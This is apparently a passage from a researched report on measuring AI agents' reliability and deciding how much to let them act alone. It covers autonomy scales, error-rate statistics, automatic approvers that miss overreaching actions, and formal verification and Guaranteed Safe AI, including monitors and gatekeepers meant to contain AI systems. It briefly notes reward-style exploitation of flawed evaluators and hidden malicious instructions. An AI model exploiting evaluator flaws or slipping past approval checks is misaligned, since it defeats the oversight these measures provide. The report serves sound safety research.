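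Feng and colleagues modelled their scale for mathematical results on the levels of driving automation. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) has a scale for research in mathematics and machine learning. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by a different Feng with McDonald and Zhang, defines levels by the user's role. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open language model, uses level names from driving to describe how much of the development work agents did.

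| Scale | Levels, from least to most autonomous | What decides the level |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | primarily human (H), collaboration (C), essentially autonomous (A) | who supplied the core mathematics |
| Zimmer and colleagues | 0 classical, 1 consultant, 2 typist, 3 collaborator, 4 research associate | which tasks the researcher hands over |
| Feng, McDonald and Zhang | user as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer | the role the developer gives the user |
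| *ZGCM-1* | L1 to L5 | ratings by nine contributors, task by task |

The autonomy levels describe how humans and AI divided the work, and none depends on a measured error rate. The Aletheia scale also rates mathematical significance, from 0 for negligible novelty to 4 for a landmark breakthrough. Feng and colleagues rate Aletheia's solution to Erdős problem 1051 as A1, where the letter gives the autonomy level and the number gives the significance. But most of the Erdős solutions that experts graded were wrong, so an A describes how one proof was produced and does not justify leaving the system unsupervised.

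Zimmer and colleagues' level 4 has the same limitation. Their longest session ran for over 20 hours without human intervention, but they say the researcher still has to review the results rigorously.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang come closest to using reliability in a separate proposal called *assisted evaluation*. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it gets the highest level. Otherwise, it repeats the tasks with a little more help from a standby user each time until it passes. A threshold of 95% would resemble a *d* of 5% for tasks of that length. However, the test counts every failure, so an agent that admits it found no proof scores no better than one that returns a wrong proof. Counting only unnoticed failures would make the test a much better basis for deciding when to let an agent work alone.

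*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes another scale, with six levels, but requires autonomy to be reported separately from reliability, meaning the frequency and severity of errors. This is sensible because the two can differ widely. Feng, McDonald and Zhang note that a weak agent can work alone on simple tasks, and that a developer can require a strong one to consult the user before every action.

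### How developers set autonomy in 2026

METR's time horizons, the task lengths at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time, are the best-known measurements that could inform such decisions. Both come from one fitted curve, set out in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The length at which a model succeeds with probability *p* is

$$H_p=h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

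where *h* is the 50% horizon and β controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, then β = 1 and the 95% horizon is only a nineteenth of it. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a range of 2.7 to 10.4. The 95% horizon would then be about 15 minutes.

Metavert considers the 80% horizon more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review. It is better than the 50% horizon, but a failure rate of one in five is still high for unreviewed work. Both horizons also count failures that the user would notice at once. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizons are measured in human working time, so neither is the length of time an agent can safely run.

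In practice, users seem to rely more on experience than on measured rates. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined how people used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, because they had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

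The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across new model releases, so Anthropic thinks growing trust was probably part of the reason.

Asking a person to approve everything doesn't work well either. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of approval requests and tend to stop reading them closely. Anthropic instead sorts actions by the harm they could do. Reading files and making edits the user can easily reverse need no approval, while another model judges riskier actions. If that model keeps refusing, the system hands control back to a person.

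That automatic approver blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of those that overstepped what the user had asked for. Anthropic recommends it to people who would otherwise skip approvals, but not as a replacement for careful review of high-stakes actions. In August 2026 Willison discussed a lower figure of 11%. He agreed that automatic approval was better than constant approval requests, but was uneasy about the actions it would still let through.

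Other developers limit what an agent can damage. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a website where agents can propose changes but can't publish a page or write to the live database. A mistake is easy to reverse until a person accepts the change. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of 306 practitioners, likewise found that they get reliability mainly from the design of the whole system.

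### Errors that occur together

The formula for *n* assumes that errors at each step are independent. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) suggests that this is far from true. About 30% of the agents' answers were wrong or missing. If errors were independent, exactly one of two agents using the same language model would fail a task about 42% of the time. This happened only 19% of the time, so when one agent failed, the other also failed in roughly two-thirds of cases.

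This matters most when a system relies on several checkers. In the table's second row, a checker that passes 5% of wrong steps sets a limit of 2 steps. Adding a second, independent and equally strict checker would raise the limit to 43, assuming the pair still rejects only 10% of right steps. If the second checker also accepts two-thirds of the wrong steps that the first one accepts, the limit is 3.

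When many runs depend on the same lemma, they can all fail together, even if each one stays within its own limit. An organisation that runs many agents therefore needs a second limit on how much work can depend on any one unchecked result.

### Rates that change with the task

An error rate measured on easy problems can set a dangerously high limit on how many steps a system may take alone on hard ones. With the checker that passes 0.1% of wrong steps, the limit is 107 steps when 30% of proposed steps are wrong. If 99.9% are wrong, over half of the accepted steps are wrong and the limit falls to zero. Aletheia's drop in accuracy from olympiad-style problems to open Erdős problems fits this pattern.

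How often agents check their work can also change. The agents in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* did so in 83% of their first ten tasks and 68% of the next ten. Their error rate went from 31% to 29%, but a limit on what they could do alone would have been out of date if it was based on how often they checked at the start.

One remedy is to keep re-estimating the rates. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from benchmark results and updating each step's success rate whenever the agent succeeds or the user corrects it. This works best for common errors, because a rare error may not appear in the record until after it has caused harm.

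### Rare but severe failures

A single value of *d* treats all failures alike. Suppose 5% of runs fail and a failure usually loses 10 hours, which averages half an hour per run. If one failure in 1,000 loses 100,000 hours instead, those rare failures add an average of five hours per run, ten times as much as all the others. A test of 1,000 runs would produce about 50 failures and have a 95% chance of including no severe one.

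Restricting actions is a better way to deal with such failures than shortening every run. In Anthropic's data, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, so a person who approved just those would see about one action in 125. Recognising them is difficult, however, and Feng, McDonald and Zhang warn that an agent may not reliably identify which actions are consequential.

Failure rates on ordinary tasks are even less useful against an attacker, who looks for a case in which the system fails. Willison worries more about malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads than about accidents.

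### How many trials a small error rate needs

Suppose experts check *N* accepted steps and find no errors. If the undetected error rate is *u*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *u*)ᴺ, which falls below 5% once *u* exceeds about 3/*N*. The experts can therefore be 95% confident that *u* is below about 3/*N*. If they find one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/*N*.

Putting 3/*N* into the rule gives a limit of about *dN*/3 steps. With *d* = 5%, experts must check about 60 steps without finding an error for each step the system may take alone. An interval of 107 steps needs about 6,300 error-free steps. An interval of 108,000 needs 6.3 million, which would take one person more than 50 working years to check at a minute per step. The checked steps must also resemble the future work, and a new model may require a new test.

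Published tests are much smaller than that. Anthropic's 17% came from only 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Testing the proposer and the checker separately makes the system's failure rate easier to estimate. The proposer's error rate is usually high enough to measure with a few hundred trials. The checker's false-accept rate is harder to measure, because showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million wrong proposals, all rejected. A correctness proof like con-leche's replaces those trials with an argument that covers every possible input, subject to the proof's assumptions. Nobody has such a proof for a learned checker, so how long it can run unsupervised depends on how much of its work experts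 have been able to check.

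## Does the method work outside mathematics?

Lean can check a proof because the formal statement contains everything the proof has to establish. Most other tasks have no statement this complete, so their checkers are weaker. The table lists four kinds of task, starting with the one that has the best checker.

| Task | What a checker can settle | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Software with a written specification | whether the program meets it on every input | whether it describes what users want |
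| Planning under written rules | whether plans work under those rules | whether the rules match reality |
| Problems with a score but no proof | how well a candidate does on the test | whether the score rewards the right thing |
| Action in the physical and social world | whether an action is safe according to a model | whether the model and the definition of harm are right |

### Software with a written specification

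A *specification* states what a program must do, such as "return the same numbers in increasing order". If both are written in Lean, the claim that the program meets its specification is a theorem. Its proof covers every possible input, whereas a test covers only one.

VeriContest, a benchmark published in May 2026, has 1,007 competition programming problems in Rust, each with an expert-reviewed specification. GPT-5.5 had the best scores of the ten models tested. It wrote correct code from the English description on its first attempt 92% of the time. When given the code and the specification, it proved that the code met the specification only 14% of the time.

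Five months later, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, reported proofs for every problem. Their company, Asymptotic, makes software that translates Rust programs and their specifications into Lean. The software turned the problems into 1,325 theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved them all in about 35 hours. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

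One of the programs reverses the digits of a number in a loop. It keeps track of a pair, the digits still to process and the result so far. For 123, the pair goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and finally (0, 321). To prove the program correct, Claude needed an *invariant*, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. Its invariant was that finishing the reversal from the current pair, as the specification defines it, gives the expected answer, so when no digits are left, the result must be right.

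The rise from 14% to 100% exaggerates the progress, because GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each proof while Claude could revise its work up to 40 times. Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Opus 5.5 the benchmark's original proof task on the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts, though it may have seen the published proofs in training.

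A much smaller model can do some of this work with an explicit planner. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model with 8 billion parameters to split a theorem about a program into lemmas, much as LEAP does in mathematics. Random tests check each lemma for counterexamples. The planner favours splits whose lemmas contain far fewer operators than the theorem. In one example, it split a theorem with 18 operators into two lemmas with seven and eight.

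This system proved 62.0% of 427 tasks, compared with 23.8% for the best existing prover, which used a different search method and budget. The random tester also found counterexamples to 47 of the tasks, which were impossible to prove because the program didn't meet its specification. GPT-5.2 had written 24 of these 47 programs, and the researchers had checked them by hand.

### Why the specification becomes the weak point

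A proof can't reveal a mistake in the specification. If a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable specification on its first attempt for only 48% of VeriContest problems. The benchmark mainly tests a specification by running it on correct outputs, which it must accept, and on altered ones, which it must reject. An altered output with a number missing would expose the mistake in the sorting example. Newer models may do better, but if the same model writes the specification, the program and the proof, it can misread the request and produce a valid proof that the program meets the wrong specification.

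Serbanuta and colleagues avoided most of this problem by starting with specifications that experts had reviewed, though they still had to restate these for their own software. The benchmark's tests confirmed 658 of the restated versions. Most of the others either were reviewed individually by an AI agent or belonged to two groups, totalling 178, from which the team reviewed a sample of 40 and found no errors. The team doesn't know how far its result carries over to customers' code, where the specifications have to be written from scratch.

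Proof works best when the specification is short and the program is hard to understand. *FizzBuzz at the Frontier* (Gopinathan, 2026) describes an extreme case. FizzBuzz is a counting game in which players say "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 5 and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. AI agents wrote 1,053 lines of low-level processor instructions that print the sequence faster than any program written by a person. One Lean theorem covers every byte of the output, so a reader can check the rules of FizzBuzz in a minute and doesn't need to read the instructions. However, the theorem depends on a formal model of the processor and the operating system. If that model misdescribes one instruction, the output could be wrong even though the proof is valid.

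### Planning with proofs that cover a whole domain

A program like VAL checks one plan at a time. That is enough for the LLM-Modulo loop, but such a program can't determine whether a shorter plan exists. In two recent systems, a language model writes a reusable program and a Lean proof that covers every problem of a certain type.

In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) wanted plans that are provably as short as possible. Their planner uses A*, a standard search method that repeatedly extends the partial plan with the lowest total of steps taken and estimated steps left. The estimate comes from a *heuristic*. A* finds a shortest plan whenever a plan exists, provided the heuristic never overestimates; otherwise it may miss the shortest plan.

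One of their domains is about a lift. Each action moves the lift to another floor, lets a passenger board or lets one leave. The heuristic that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote is

$$h=2W+R+F$$

where *W* is the number of passengers waiting, *R* is the number riding and *F* is the number of other floors the lift still has to visit. Suppose the lift is on floor 1, and passengers on floors 2 and 5 both want to go to floor 8. Then *h* = 4 + 0 + 3 = 7, which is exactly how many actions they need. The Lean proof shows that no action lowers *h* by more than one and that *h* is zero once everyone has arrived. The estimate therefore can't exceed the true number of actions.

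GPT-5.6 Sol produced a heuristic with a valid proof for each of the 13 domains, at an average cost of $17.30 per heuristic. With these heuristics, LeanPlan solved 348 of 1,170 test problems, compared with 272 for Scorpion, a leading planner. Over half of that lead came from one domain, and Scorpion did better in five others. A heuristic that always returns zero would also pass the proof check, but it would give the search no guidance. The system therefore needs both a proof that a heuristic is safe to use and practice problems to measure how useful it is.

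In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model write programs meant to produce a working plan for every valid problem in a domain, though not necessarily the shortest plan. In 12 of 13 domains, the model produced a program and a proof that it always works, taking 9 to 54 minutes per domain. In the remaining domain, the program solved all the test problems, but the model couldn't prove that it always would. The researchers supplied strategies that earlier work had already found, so the main advance is in the proofs.

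Someone still has to define what counts as a valid problem. In one domain, a worker collects spanners to tighten nuts, and each spanner works only once, so no program can succeed if there are fewer spanners than nuts. Stein and colleagues wrote such conditions by hand. LeanPlan's model chooses its own, and the planner checks them before each search. The planner rejected three of the 1,170 test problems for not meeting the conditions. The same kind of check exposed an error in a competition's training problems, where a robot stood on a tile that was listed as clear.

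Neither system compares its rules with a real lift or workshop. Pereira and colleagues warn that an inaccurate model can still lead to unsafe plans.

### Problems with a score but no proof

In many design problems, the goal is to improve a number rather than to prove a statement. Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch for such problems in December 2023. A language model writes a program, and a separate evaluator runs it and gives it a score. The model then receives some of the best programs so far and tries to write a better one. AlphaEvolve, which followed in May 2025, uses stronger models and can work on much larger programs.

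Sometimes the evaluator is as reliable as a proof checker. FunSearch found a *cap set* of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. A cap set is a set of grid points in which no three lie on a line, where each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 and lines wrap around the edges. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a program can check the set by going through its 130,816 pairs. AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method from 1969. Ordinary algebra can confirm that the method works, though neither this check nor the one for cap sets rules out a better answer.

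The score means less when the output is a method for future use, such as a rule for packing items into boxes. A rule that does well on the test examples may do badly on others, and Pereira and colleagues note that none of these systems proves anything about cases outside the test.

The search may also exploit a mistake in the evaluator. Suppose the cap-set evaluator checked for lines only among distinct points but counted every entry in the list, including repeats. A program could then beat every record by listing one point a million times. Anyone who looked at the list would notice, but a simulation that slightly underestimates the load on a bridge could go unnoticed for much longer.

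### Guaranteed Safe AI

A power grid or a hospital has no complete rule book, and nobody can try out every dangerous action to give it a score. David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a way to use proofs in such settings in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their design has three parts:

- A *world model* describes what could happen as a result of the AI's output.
- A *safety specification* defines what must not happen.
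- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For a power grid, the specification might require the voltage to stay within certain limits. The verifier might then prove that a proposed action has less than a one-in-a-million chance of pushing the voltage outside those limits in the next hour.

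Such a proof is about the model. If δ is the limit it establishes and μ is the chance that reality does something the model rules out, then the real risk can be as high as

$$\delta+\mu$$

If δ is one in a million and μ is 1%, the risk could be about 1%, and a stronger proof would hardly reduce it. The dispute over the proposal is largely about how small anyone can make μ.

### The critics' case

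Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers formally verified parts of the onboard software, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

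Biology is harder to model than a landing. Some supporters of formal verification have proposed DNA synthesis machines that come with a proof that they can't make anything harmful. Dickson replies that predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating about 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

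Harm is also difficult to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it out of context, so a rule against fake images wouldn't prevent misinformation. Brando Miranda is more hopeful in *Asking the Right Question*, where he sees no reason in principle why values, or even love, couldn't be expressed formally. But no proof assistant can settle whether the formula matches what people mean, so they would still have to agree on that themselves.

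Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only replaces one problem with another, because developers would have to convince everyone else that the world model is accurate. He would rather they spent that time studying specific threats. He also points out that even a small language model is far too large for today's verification tools. This objection is weaker, because a verifier can check a model's outputs without analysing the model itself.

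### The proposers' reply

Nora Ammann, who worked on the UK programme described below and now directs it, answers the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She mainly argues that a world model can be cautious without being exact. For example, it can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself. For DNA, she suggests checking whether any protein made by a virus could help it enter a human cell. This requires a model of a tiny patch of cell membrane instead of a whole body, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

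This answers the demand for whole-body simulations well, but the proof would establish much less than "this DNA is harmless". Dickson also mentions using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert DNA directly into human cells. That DNA wouldn't need a viral protein to get in.

Ammann also proposes a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a simple backup controller when they disagree. The verifier would then only have to prove that the backup could still make the system safe after the next step or two. The guarantee depends on the model, so the monitor is there for cases in which the model is wrong. This answers a commenter on her post, who objected that a real guarantee would make a monitor unnecessary. The monitor helps only if there is time to react, so it suits a power grid better than a DNA synthesiser.

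She accepts that the approach doesn't suit problems that depend on what individual people do, or chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. Yet she hopes it can contain AI systems clever enough to exploit human psychology, and another commenter asked how anyone could build a cautious model of human psychology. One of her ideas needs no such model, because the system would accept an answer only with a proof that it is the sole correct one. The AI could then choose only between giving that answer and staying silent. Few practical problems have exactly one correct answer, but she would allow a limited choice when there is more than one.

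### What the UK programme has done

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the most direct attempt to put the proposal into practice. ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would limit the risks from other AI agents, with safety guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aviation.

The programme has since moved towards software. Dalrymple, its first director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved so quickly that training specialised ones no longer seemed worthwhile. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that training to tools for writing formal models and checking proofs. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

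ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. Its *Safeguarded AI* page instead invited proposals on security-critical software, due by 1 July 2026. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, so part of the programme aims to help people write and inspect them.

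The change means that fewer projects will test the original idea, but it isn't evidence that the idea failed. ARIA gave urgency and faster feedback as its reasons, and it let the first projects on physical systems finish.

Software is also where the approach has its best record. Ammann cites HACMS, an American defence research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real machines, including a helicopter. The tests showed that proofs can help keep attackers out of a helicopter's computers, but not that proofs can ensure that the helicopter flies safely.

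### A result that would show the method extends beyond code

A verified firewall in a power station would be valuable, but its proof would still be about software. To show that the method works beyond code, researchers would have to use it to prove a claim about the physical world that turns out to be true.

Controlling part of a power grid would be a good test. The developers would publish the world model, the specification and the claimed limit on risk in advance. Outsiders would then count how often the voltage left the safe range and how often something happened that the model had ruled out. The second count would be more informative, because it measures μ directly and can reveal a bad model before there is an accident. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models whose errors can be measured, which would make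 such counts easier.

Showing with 95% confidence that μ is below one in 1,000 per day would take about 3,000 days without a surprise. That is over eight years at one site, or 100 days at 30 sites if their surprises are independent. They wouldn't be independent in a storm that hit all the sites. The system would also have to run the grid about as cheaply as an ordinary controller. Otherwise its developers could pass the test with a model so cautious that the verifier approved almost nothing.

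Voltage limits are easy to write down, but for a harm such as misinformation, researchers would also need people to judge a sample of approved and rejected outputs without knowing which ones the verifier had approved. The whole system's false-accept rate would be the share of harmful outputs that the verifier had approved, even if every proof was valid.
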